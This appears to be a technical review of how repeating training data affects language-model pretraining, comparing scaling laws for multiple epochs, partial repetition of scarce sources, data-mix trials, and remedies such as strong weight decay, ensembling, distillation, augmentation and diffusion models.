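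### Spending more computation on a fixed corpus

A developer who has run out of new text but still has computing power can train for more passes, enlarge the model, or do both. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend doing both, increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the model size. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. The model sized using their scaling law had 27% fewer parameters than the one sized using the Chinchilla law, trained for more passes over the text, and reached a lower loss.

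Lovelace and colleagues recommend the opposite beyond a certain amount of computation: a larger model and fewer passes. They trace the disagreement to the Muennighoff law's underlying constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting their own. Those constants accounted for only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff's single-pass runs, which involve no repetition, while constants fitted to those runs accounted for 99%.

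The poor fit distorted the discount on surplus parameters. With the corrected constants, the value that governs this discount rises from 5.3 to 3,294, which effectively removes the discount. The law's recommendation for 25 billion tokens then reverses and favours larger models.

This undermines the argument for smaller models, but not the measurement that the smaller model performed better on a corpus of 25 billion tokens. Lovelace and colleagues trained on at most 500 million unique tokens, with fewer than three unique tokens per parameter, so both results could be right for their own conditions.

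Chai and Xiong's result falls between the two. In their fitted law, the best model size and number of passes each grow with about the square root of computation, and the run stays at 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter. The gains end close to the critical epoch count. For 1 billion unique tokens, predicted loss is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, and any further computation makes the model worse. Before that point, the exact split between model size and passes matters little. A developer who ignored the effect of repetition when choosing it would raise the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

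That end point holds only for models with at least five training tokens per parameter, the lower edge of the grid. Lovelace and colleagues trained a 2.2-billion-parameter model on just 0.7 tokens per parameter, and it beat the 700-million-parameter model that had used half the computation. Larger models can therefore continue to help after Chai and Xiong's formula turns upwards, at least with some weight decay.

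With ordinary weight decay, following the Lovelace law to spend more computation also eventually made the model worse on both corpora. For the same 500 million tokens and 3 × 10^19 operations, the recommended model had 5 billion parameters and was trained for two passes. Its perplexity was 18.2, worse than the 17.7 that the 2.2-billion-parameter model had reached with two thirds of the computation. On 250 million tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters and two passes reached 23.1, while one with 700 million parameters and five passes had reached 22.9 with half the computation.

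Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, build such a limit into their formula:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c · N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. The three parts of h account for a model that is too small, a run that is too short, and a model that is too large for its unique data. As N increases, the first part shrinks and the last part grows, so every corpus has a best model size. A model larger than that does worse even with unlimited training. Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine sets of experiments, five of them published studies of language models. In each test, they used the formula to predict runs with more computation or more data than the runs it was fitted to. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests.

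The overfitting term in Bryant and Liu's formula does not include the number of passes. This seems to contradict both Lovelace and Chai, mostly because the groups define loss differently. Bryant and Liu use the lowest held-out loss reached at any time in a run, as if training had stopped there, whereas the other two groups use the loss at the end. Bryant and Liu's formula does not help decide when to stop, but it suggests that early stopping alone cannot fix overfitting in a model that is too large for its corpus. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that much stronger weight decay and averaging over several models might.

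### A dispute over tokens per parameter

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They found that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, whereas Chai and Xiong found that they gain value. The two results therefore support opposite choices about how often to repeat text when training a small model on a great deal of it.

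Qin and colleagues start from the effective-data formula but let R* vary:

R* = K · (U/N)^(−0.42) · N^(−0.41)

R* is the most that repetition can add, measured in multiples of the corpus. With their fitted value of K, R* for a model with 0.2 billion parameters is about 11 at five unique tokens per parameter and about 6 at 20. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, it is only about 2. They conclude that four passes are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and that fewer are better for larger models or larger corpora. Those sizes are well outside the range of their runs.

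The two groups count tokens per parameter differently, since Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens. This does not resolve the conflict, because the two ratios rise and fall together for a given number of passes.

A likelier cause is how Qin and colleagues estimated the value of a repeated token. They fitted a law to all their runs and used it to calculate how many fresh tokens each repeated run was worth. At large budgets, the loss falls so slowly that a tiny error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the number of tokens. Their law was typically off by about 4% on single-pass runs, whereas four passes raised the loss by only 0.5% in the largest experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the single-pass fit carry over into their estimate of a repeated token's value and can push it above 1.

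Chai and Xiong tried both methods on their own grid. Values of η taken from a fitted law showed no consistent trend with tokens per parameter, while those read from measured single-pass curves rose. But direct measurement is imprecise at large budgets. When they trained a model with 59 million parameters for two passes over 25 billion tokens, η was 0.85, but a change in loss of 0.002 bits per byte could have moved it as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

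Multiplied out, Qin's formula makes R* proportional to U^(−0.42) · N^(0.01). It therefore predicts that the value of repetition hardly depends on model size (N) for a fixed corpus, and that larger corpora (U) tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong's runs on 1 billion tokens contradict the first prediction, because the value of a repeated token at four passes fell from 0.81 to 0.59 as models grew from 59 million to 1 billion parameters. The experiments by Yan and colleagues contradict the second. The exponents are uncertain, though, and the 95% interval for the exponent on U runs from −0.71 to −0.15.

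On balance the evidence favours Chai and Xiong, but it is not conclusive. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for their runs and used values as high as 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. Strong weight decay might change how the value of repeats depends on the budget, and nobody has yet tested this by comparison with single-pass curves from the same recipe.

### How far the formulas reach

All these laws come from models far smaller than the ones companies now release. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their penalty to runs on repeated data with at most 500 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 5 billion. Chai and Xiong's grid goes up to 361 million parameters, and their other runs go up to 2 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the largest experiments, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, but Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

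Even within this range, the cost of repetition seems to grow with model size more slowly than Chai and Xiong's formula implies. Their runs on fixed corpora allow a comparison between four passes over 1 billion tokens and one pass over 4 billion:

| Parameters | Measured excess loss (bits per byte) | Excess loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 59 million | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 252 million | 0.012 | 0.017 |
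| 511 million | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| 1 billion | 0.024 | 0.068 |

The formula gets the direction right, but at 1 billion parameters it predicts nearly three times the measured penalty. That model is slightly outside the grid, at about four training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong saw a similar slowdown in another set of runs, which used mixed text, and they accept that the effect of size varies with the set-up.

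The 8.7-billion-parameter run by Muennighoff and colleagues is a harder test because it is much larger than the models behind the other laws. Its excess of 0.5%, on a loss slightly above 2, is about 0.01. For four passes over its 44 billion tokens, the short version of the Lovelace law gives 0.014, Chai and Xiong's formula about 0.03, and the long version of the Lovelace law and Qin's law about 0.04 each. A few passes may therefore raise the loss of large models less than small experiments suggest. But this is a single comparison, on different text and with a different training recipe, and a four-pass run doesn't show how large models respond to heavier repetition.

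## Repeating only part of the data

Developers usually repeat a small, valuable source, such as an encyclopaedia, rather than a whole corpus. The model sees that source several times and the rest of the text once. Web collections also contain unplanned repeats, because deduplication software misses some copies. In both cases most of the training text is new, so the formulas for repeating a whole corpus don't directly apply.

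### The worst repeat count

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) ran the first controlled study, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. In one run they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so repeats made up about a tenth of training and the rest was new. A model with 800 million parameters did no better than one with 400 million. Repeated data could also make the held-out loss rise midway through training. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage was greatest when the repeated text was small enough for the model to memorise but large enough to use up much of its capacity.

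They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so small models had far more text per parameter than large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, ran a similar experiment but scaled the amount of text with model size, usually at 20 tokens per parameter. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages. New documents supplied 90% of the tokens. The other 10% were copies of documents from a separate pool, scattered at random through the run. They kept that 10% share fixed and varied the size of the pool, so a run might repeat 1% of the corpus 10 times or 0.01% of it 1,000 times.

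The held-out loss was highest at an intermediate repeat count:

| Parameters | Worst repeat count | Size of the repeated pool | Computation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | 50,000 tokens | 19% |
| 344 million | about 155 | 4.5 million tokens | 33% |

The last column shows how much less computation a run without repeats would have needed to reach the same loss. At its worst repeat count, the largest model did only as well as a run on new text with two thirds of the computation. The repeats made up a tenth of the tokens but hurt the loss as much as losing a third of the computation, so the developer would have done better to leave that text out.

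The rise in loss behind this figure is small, about 0.08 on a loss of 2.9. It corresponds to so much computation because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Chudnovsky and colleagues converted loss to computation with a three-constant curve fitted to only six runs, and they treat the percentages as rough. They are more confident in the peak itself, which appeared at every model size and raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%.

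The worst repeat count fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, with an exponent of −0.96. Extrapolating to 10 billion parameters gives a worst count of about six, but a model that size is almost 30 times larger than any in the experiment. The trend must fail before about 60 billion parameters, where it would reach a repeat count of one, which means no repetition. According to the abstract, the most damaging pool grows faster than computation, but the fitted exponent of 0.93 means it grows slightly slower.

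### Why the damage peaks

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a linear regression, which has none of a language model's architecture. The labels contain no noise, but the regression is given only some of the features that determine them. The missing features shift each label by an amount the regression cannot predict from the features it has. Across many different examples, these shifts largely cancel out. Copies of one example all have the same shift, so the regression fits it as if it were a real pattern, and each further copy increases the error.

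Suppose the training set has some unique examples and a pool of others that each appear R times. The expected error on new data is then

S · [1 + tr(M⁻¹ · (C_u + R²·C_d) · M⁻¹)], with M = C_u + R·C_d

S is the strength of the hidden features, and the 1 represents the error these features cause regardless of how much data there is. C_u and C_d are matrices that summarise the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The copies count R times in M, which measures how much evidence the learner appears to have, but R² times in the middle term, which measures the misleading shifts. If fresh examples replaced the copies, both factors would be R.

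As an illustration, take a learner with 100 visible features, 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 further training rows that come from the pool. The formula gives approximately these results:

| Examples in the pool | Times each appears | Avoidable error, as a share of the unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 50 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 200 | 3.5% |
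| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

A single example can mislead the learner about only one combination of features, however often it appears. With 100 examples the learner can be wrong about many combinations, but ten copies of each are too few to outweigh the unique data. The damage is greatest in between, at roughly 90 repeats of each example. This is the number of unique examples divided by the number of visible features, where the copies of one example weigh about as much as all the unique evidence on the same combination of features.

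The regression explains why a peak exists better than it explains where the peak lies. With ten times as many features and ten times as many examples, the formula would still put the worst point at about 90 repeats. The language models' training text also grew in proportion to their size, but their worst repeat count fell from 1,400 to 155 as the models grew.

### Spacing and spreading the repeats

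Few developers would repeat a source 155 times on purpose. Chai and Xiong tested lower counts, up to 32, in models with 45 million parameters trained on web text, code or books. They drew part of each run's tokens from a repeated subset and the rest from new text of the same kind. All nine combinations they tried gave a higher loss than an equally long run on fresh data.

The damage was nevertheless only about a quarter of what their whole-corpus formula implied when scaled down to the repeated share. At a given repeat count, the damage was roughly proportional to that share, and halving the share cut it by slightly more than half. In further runs on web text, with models of up to 2 billion parameters, they estimated how many repeats keep the excess loss within 0.01 bits per byte. The limit is about 2.7 · f^(−0.87), where f is the share of training tokens that come from the repeated subset,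 or about 5 repeats when the subset supplies half the tokens and about 20 when it supplies a tenth.

Two runs can have the same number of total tokens, unique tokens and extra exposures and still differ in loss. Chai and Xiong compared runs matched in this way. In one, a subset seen twice filled half of the run, and in the other, a smaller subset seen four times filled a third. Concentrating the repeats on the smaller subset raised the loss by 0.004 bits per byte. The effect is tiny, but the loss was higher in all 18 paired comparisons.

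The order in which data is repeated matters far more. Using a corpus of 1 billion tokens, Chai and Xiong compared the usual several passes through the whole corpus with replaying each shard (a block of the corpus) several times in a row before moving to the next. The model saw the same text equally often either way, but consecutive replay raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, several times the total gain from extra passes in their other runs on a corpus this size. Shuffling the shards within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

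Consecutive replay also distorts a common check for memorisation, the gap between a model's loss on unseen text and its loss on training text. For a model with 511 million parameters and eight repeats, the gap was 0.10 bits per byte with spaced passes and only 0.005 with consecutive replay. A gap that small would normally suggest that the model had learned general patterns instead of particular passages, but its loss on unseen text was worse with consecutive replay. The model probably forgot the early shards while it trained on later ones, which raised its loss on seen text too. Developers therefore can't use a narrow gap as evidence of generalisation without also checking the loss on unseen text.

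### Scarce text in a general mix

In all these experiments, the repeated text came from the same source as the new text, so repetition had no benefit that fresh data could not provide. But if a developer has 50 million tokens of German and unlimited English, repeating the German text can be worthwhile because more English is a poor substitute for it.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case in more than 2,000 runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed limited amounts of German, French, Swahili, mathematics or other specialised text into general English text and measured the loss on the scarce text. The best number of repeats rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20 in the German runs. Larger models began to overfit after fewer repeats, but they still reached a lower loss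 than smaller models before that happened.

General text seems to delay overfitting because it keeps supplying new examples between the repeats. A rough comparison across studies supports this. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with 680 million parameters on only 100 million tokens, six passes worked best. Wang and Kanamori gave a model with 520 million parameters the same amount of scarce text but drew 20% of its training tokens from the general web. Of the pass counts they tested, 8 worked best for medical text and 12 for legal text. The German runs with the highest optimal pass counts used a far larger share of general text. The three groups used different text and training settings, so the trend is suggestive at most.

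Sedova and colleagues turned their results into a formula for choosing the mix:

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ·h

D_eff = (1 − h)·D + τ·U·[1 + r₁·(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/r₁))]

L is the loss on the scarce source, h is the share of training tokens that come from it, and U is the number of unique tokens it contains. The repeat count R is therefore h·D/U. The general text contributes (1 − h)·D tokens at full value. The scarce text contributes effective data, with the same diminishing value per repeat that Muennighoff and colleagues used for a whole corpus. The constant τ sets how much a token of scarce text is worth relative to a token of general text, r₁ sets how quickly repeats lose value, and γ·h is a penalty for giving the scarce source a large share.

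They fitted the formula to the first half of each run and used it to predict the second half. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the German runs, weighted towards heavy repetition, compared with 78% for a version that counted every repeat as new text. They also used the formula to pick mixes. In the median case, the best possible mix would have needed 26% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as the chosen mix, and in the worst tenth of cases it would have needed at least 76% fewer. For mixes chosen with the version that counted repeats as new text, the median was 88% fewer.

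The formula is less useful for planning a larger model. When Sedova and colleagues fitted a version of it to small models and tested it on the largest, it accounted for 65% of the variation in German, against 59% for the version that ignored repetition. The formula also has the same flaw as the effective-data law for a whole corpus. For a fixed share of scarce text, D_eff grows throughout training, so the predicted loss never rises, but the measured loss rose in runs with heavy repetition.

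Sometimes a developer can enlarge the scarce source by accepting slightly worse text. Sedova and colleagues scored web pages for quality and trained models with 100 million parameters on different quality bands. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss with the top 1% of pages, a pool of just 26 million tokens, was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles. A stricter filter, which kept only pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles, worked best for runs of up to about 5 billion tokens. The broader band did better in longer runs.

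Li and colleagues recommend far fewer repeats than 15 to 20. Code did best with 4 or 5 repeats and Wikipedia with 3 or 4, close to the counts mentioned earlier for mathematics (5 or 6) and medical text (3 or 4). But the unique domain text made up 2.5% to 10% of their training tokens, so each extra pass displaced a lot of web text.

In the German runs, the scarce source was often a much smaller part of the total. Sedova and colleagues also ran mixes in which Wikipedia and scientific papers were both scarce. When the two sources held 0.4% as many unique tokens as the whole run, the best number of repeats was about 30. When they held 10%, it stayed below seven, which is close to the results of Li and colleagues. The size of the source relative to the run therefore explains most of the apparent disagreement over the number of repeats, but not all of it, because Li and colleagues found almost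 no change in the best number between 2.5% and 10%.

At these modest counts, the harm seems to stay within the repeated domain. Li and colleagues kept the share of mathematics constant and replaced unique text with up to four passes over a smaller set. Loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed.

### Why small trial runs mislead

Developers often choose a data mix by testing several in short runs and using the best one for the full run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show how this fails when one source is scarce. They mixed WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, into web text. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model and a full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mix was 15% WikiText, or about five passes over it.

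A trial with a sixteenth of the tokens uses only 232 million. Even if it trained only on WikiText, it would go through the dataset just twice, so the harm from heavy repetition would not appear. As a result, the best share of WikiText in the trial was 100%, which was 85 percentage points too high.

The remedy is to shrink the scarce source in proportion to the run. If the trial uses a sixteenth of WikiText as well as a sixteenth of the tokens, every mix repeats WikiText as often in the trial as in the full run. A single set of these trials came within 10 percentage points of the best mix. When Zhou and colleagues didn't shrink WikiText, they needed trials at two lengths and a straight line fitted to the results to come within 9 points. Matching the repeat count therefore cut the total trial length for each mix from about 19% of the full run to 6%, a smaller reduction than the difference between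 85 and 10 points suggests.

The method failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. It missed by 55 points, while the ordinary trial missed by 25. That model did best with about 24 passes in the full run. A sixteenth of WikiText, about 7 million tokens, was probably too little for it to learn from. With two scarce sources instead of one, a single trial length was not enough, but two trial lengths were enough for a model with 757 million parameters.

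Trials on a smaller model also tend to overestimate the best number of repeats, because a larger model given the same scarce text usually needs fewer. Wang and Kanamori suggest using small models to choose a short list of repeat counts instead of a single one. They train three small models at several repeat counts and record how far each count falls short of the best one. For each count, they fit a line through these shortfalls against the logarithm of model size and extend it to the large model. They keep the three counts with the smallest predicted shortfalls. For their model with 520 million parameters, the short lists were 4, 8 and 12 for medical text and 8, 12 and 16 for legal text. Both lists contained the best of the seven counts they tested, and the method would have used about a third as much compute as testing all seven.

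Li and colleagues give simpler advice: a repetition count that is safe for a small model is also safe for a large one. They increased the amount of scarce text in proportion to model size, so the advice does not cover a developer whose supply is fixed.

Stopping trials early can also reverse a ranking. Halfway through one set of runs by Chai and Xiong, excess loss was 0.116 bits per byte when text repeated 32 times filled half the run, and 0.068 when the whole corpus was repeated eight times. By the end, the whole-corpus run was worse, at 0.169 compared with about 0.14. The order changed only in the last tenth of training, as the learning rate fell towards zero.

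### Whether predictable text tolerates more repetition

A developer with several scarce sources has to decide which to repeat most. Li and colleagues found that domains with a lower loss did best with more repeats, while Chai and Xiong found that more predictable sources got worse faster. They measured predictability by entropy, which is low when a few distinct tokens account for most of the text. Across seven sources, the correlation between entropy and the rise in loss by 16 passes was −0.89, and code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its best loss.

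A difference in design could explain this conflict. Chai and Xiong trained on each source alone, so extra passes did not displace other data. Li and colleagues trained on mixes, where each extra pass also raised the domain's share of the run. When the domain's unique text equaled 10% of the run, five passes made the domain half of all training. A domain that differs greatly from web text may gain so much from the larger share that its best repeat count is high, even if repetition itself harms it.

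Li and colleagues removed this effect by keeping the domain's share constant and comparing one pass over a large set with several passes over a smaller one. For mathematics, going from one pass to four barely raised the loss. The loss on Wikipedia got clearly worse beyond two passes, and code and medical text behaved more like Wikipedia than like mathematics. Much of code's apparent tolerance for repetition had therefore come from its larger share of the data.

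In Chai and Xiong's experiments, code and web text also respond more alike to repetition when the repeats are mixed with new text. When they repeated the whole corpus, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, 12 passes over code were worse than one by at least 0.16 bits per byte, while 12 passes over web text were still better than one. When only half of each run consisted of repeated data, a subset used eight times, the damage was nearly the same for both: 0.034 for code and 0.032 for web text in the smallest model, and 0.027 and 0.022 in the largest. Tests that train only on repeated code therefore overstate the harm from a few repeats of code mixed with new text.

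The results for mathematics are harder to reconcile. Mathematics remained robust when its share was held constant, so its larger share cannot explain its high repeat count. Li and colleagues used a collection of problems with step-by-step solutions, and Chai and Xiong's sources included nothing closely comparable. A model may keep learning methods from such solutions on later passes, whereas another pass over an encyclopaedia mostly repeats facts about particular people and places. Li and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, which allowed more repeats in their tests, while Chai and Xiong lowered it towards the end. This difference could shift the best repeat count for every source, but it would not explain why their ranking changed.

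The difference in design thus explains much of the conflict over code but not the result on mathematics. Neither entropy nor loss is a reliable guide to how many times to repeat a new source. The correlations rest on seven sources in one study and four domains in the other, and neither group trained on the same source both alone and in a general mix.

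## Training changes that let a fixed corpus be reused longer

The best number of passes depends on the training method as well as the text. Most of the models described so far saw the same tokens in the same form on every pass and were trained with weak weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Developers can change the form of the tokens and the strength of the weight decay, and several such changes let a model make many more passes over a small corpus. Some of them only postpone overfitting, so they help little if the developer already stops training at the right moment.

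### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step, in addition to the usual update that reduces the loss. The fraction is the learning rate multiplied by the decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.003, the usual setting of 0.1 removes 0.03% per step, and a setting of 1.6 removes 0.48%. Unless later examples reinforce it, a change to a parameter shrinks by half in about 2,300 steps at the first setting and about 144 at the second. Nearly every batch reinforces patterns that run through the whole corpus, but a detail found in only one document is reinforced just once per pass, so strong decay removes mostly details.

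Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together for models trained on 200 million tokens. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. With the usual decay, the largest model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even when each was trained for its own best number of passes. With tuned decay, the loss fell as models grew and closely followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The largest model then did as well as the usual recipe would have done on 2.1 times as much text. It needed only eight passes, so strong decay can improve a model without a very long run.

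Xu, Wu and colleagues found a similar gain with 100 million unique tokens in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Their model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.88 when they tuned only the number of passes, and 3.42 when they also tuned weight decay and the learning rate.

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the repetition penalty by about 70%. Under the short version of their formula, a developer could then make 3.3 times as many extra passes for the same penalty. But strong decay holds back useful changes along with the noise. In their runs, it outperformed ordinary decay only beyond a certain amount of computation, which the formula can predict.

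Kim and colleagues found no benefit from stronger weight decay when they continued training Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Shrinking a pretrained model's parameters may erase some of what it learned earlier.

### Averaging models and distilling the result

A developer with spare computing power can also train several models on the same corpus and average their scores for each possible next token. The training runs differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text. The models fit different chance patterns in the corpus, so their errors partly cancel. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory in which each model learns only some of the useful features in the data, and the average draws on more of them.

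Their main results for 200 million tokens are:

| Method | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decay, best model size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Strong decay, one model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Strong decay, one endlessly large model (predicted) | 3.43 |
| Average of eight models with 300 million parameters each | 3.32 |
| Average of endlessly many such models (predicted) | 3.27 |
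| Average of endlessly many, endlessly large models (predicted) | 3.17 |

An average of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.2 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. This estimate relies on extending one fitted curve to infinitely many models and another to infinite model size. The best average they tested, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

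The best settings for a single model are not the best for models whose outputs are averaged together. Kim and colleagues got better results from the averaged outputs when they doubled the number of passes over the data and halved the weight decay. Each model then overfitted more and did worse alone, but the models probably also differed more from one another.

Running eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, avoids most of this computation. Kim and colleagues had the eight models generate text together, without a prompt, and trained a new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The new model had a loss of 3.36, which kept 83% of the gain from averaging the eight models, and was an eighth of their combined size.

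Distillation helped even with a single teacher the same size as the student. The student's loss was lower than its teacher's and about equal to the 3.43 predicted for an infinitely large model. The student got no new information about the world, since the teacher had seen only the original corpus. Kim and colleagues suggest that the student in effect averages the teacher with a freshly trained model. They stress that the real text has to stay in the mixture, because models trained only on generated text can get worse.

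Averaging also worked in the continued training of Llama on mathematics. Averaging eight models trained on 4 billion tokens gave a mean score of 40.6% across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the comparison favours their method because the run on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

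### Making each repeat look different

Data augmentation changes the training examples so that a model is not trained on exactly the same prediction problem on every pass. It is routine in image recognition, where developers crop, flip or recolour pictures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested text augmentations on a model with 150 million parameters and a corpus of 75 million tokens (*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). They measured held-out loss with all augmentation turned off.

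| Change during training | Lowest loss | Passes at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with a blank marker | 3.910 | 28 |
| Read half the sequences backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of half the sequences to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, mostly one | 3.870 | 60 |
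| Predict one to five tokens ahead, all equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| 5% random tokens, backwards reading and mostly one ahead | 3.805 | 68 |
| 15% random tokens, backwards reading and mostly one ahead | 3.879 | 292 |

Random replacement changes tokens only in the input, so the model still has to predict the true next token. With some of the input tokens wrong, it can no longer rely on recognising an exact passage. Chen and colleagues think random tokens worked better than blanks because the model has to infer which tokens are wrong.

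Training the model to predict further ahead helped only when the target was still the next token in most sequences. The next token was the target in about 64% of sequences in the successful version, compared with only 20% in the failed version.

Moving the middle of a passage to the end, so that the model has to fill the gap, gave a lowest loss 0.07 below that of ordinary training, although Chen and colleagues describe it as having no benefit. It did not delay overfitting. The loss was lowest after 16 passes, as in ordinary training, and then rose so steeply that it was above the ordinary loss by pass 40.

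Some methods lost most of their benefit when combined. Replacing 15% of tokens with random ones while also training the model to predict further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than no augmentation. Predicting several tokens ahead requires reliable context, and random tokens make the context less reliable. Lowering the learning rate at the end of the run reduced the loss to 3.909, still well above the loss from either method alone.

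Chen and colleagues tested seven augmented models on standard benchmarks, and all seven beat the ordinary model, averaging 41.2% to 43.3% against its 41.0%. Models this small score close to chance on most of these tests, so the benchmarks add little to the evidence from held-out loss.

A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual value and far below the best settings that Kim and colleagues found, so part of the benefit might disappear with stronger decay. Xu and colleagues tested this for blanked-out tokens. In each step, they added the loss on a partly blanked copy of the text to the ordinary loss, which roughly doubles the computation. With weight decay already tuned, the extra term lowered the loss by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The gain appeared at every model size and with every random seed,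 and they estimate that it is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Augmentation therefore still helps when decay is strong, but probably much less than the results with weak decay suggest.

It also has a cost. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, explain it with text in which each token depends only on the one before. A model that knows its input may be false should predict

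Q = α · P + (1 − α) · π

The model's best prediction is αP + (1 − α)π, where P is the set of true probabilities after the token the model sees, π is how common each token is in the corpus overall, and α is the chance that the token the model sees is genuine. If α is 0.85, and a word that makes up 1% of the corpus has a 90% chance of coming next, the model should give that word a probability of only about 77%. Lowering the probability this way limits the damage from memorised chance patterns, but it makes predictions worse wherever the text really is predictable.

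Random replacement has a drawback from the first pass, but its benefit appears only once the model starts to overfit. When Shin and Kim trained models for two passes over Korean or Japanese web text, it raised the loss by 0.06. In much longer runs on ten corpora, it lowered the final loss on nine, although the difference was within the noise for two collections of database queries. The exception was a set of census records in a rigid computer-generated format, the most repetitive of the ten.

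### Splitting the same words in new ways

A gentler change keeps the text the same but varies how the software splits it into tokens. The usual method builds tokens by merging pairs of characters or word pieces that often occur together. Skipping some merges at random might split "reusing" into "re" and "using" on one pass and leave it whole on the next. Even if the model has memorised one sequence of tokens, a later pass can then train it on a different sequence for the same text.

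Chai and Xiong skipped 5% of merges while training models with 45 million parameters:

| Passes | Change in held-out loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Random splitting greatly reduced the loss at 16 passes, but 4 passes without it still gave a lower loss. Without splitting, the loss rose by 0.218 between 4 and 16 passes, and random splitting removed all but about 0.064 of that increase. The method limits the damage from a run that is too long, but it also splits the same text into more tokens, which takes more computation.

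Turning off random splitting for the last fifth of training improved short runs but worsened the 16-pass run by 0.038. The model probably had time to overfit to the fixed tokens before the run ended.

*Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) reports better results for models that, like BERT, use the text on both sides of a word. Splitting words randomly during pretraining helped most when text was scarce, and usually worked best when developers also did it in fine-tuning. Doing it only in fine-tuning sometimes made results worse, perhaps because pretraining had not included the unusual splits.

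### Diffusion models and next-token models

Masked diffusion language models, which write by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds, replace next-token prediction with a different training task. For each sequence, the software picks a random share between 0 and 1 and hides about that share of the tokens. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a new prediction task even from a sentence it has seen a hundred times. It also learns to predict text in many different orders, rather than only from left to right.

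Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 next-token models and 100 diffusion models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They also fitted the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, in which a higher constant R* means that repeated data loses value more slowly. R* was about 31 for next-token models and about 500 for diffusion models.

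Diffusion models need far more computation to catch up with next-token models. With the model size and single pass that scaling laws recommend for 100 million tokens, the diffusion model's loss was 10.65 and the next-token model's was 7.07. The computation diffusion models need to catch up grows as the amount of unique text raised to the power 2.17, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much computation. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* reports that diffusion models also need two to five times as much data as next-token models when both make a single pass with the same computation.

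Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether the variety of orders explains the advantage by training next-token models on text in several fixed orders, one left to right and the others random rearrangements. Every increase in the number of orders lowered the held-out loss, and with 16 orders it came close to that of diffusion. Hiding some input tokens from an ordinary next-token model did not help in their experiments.

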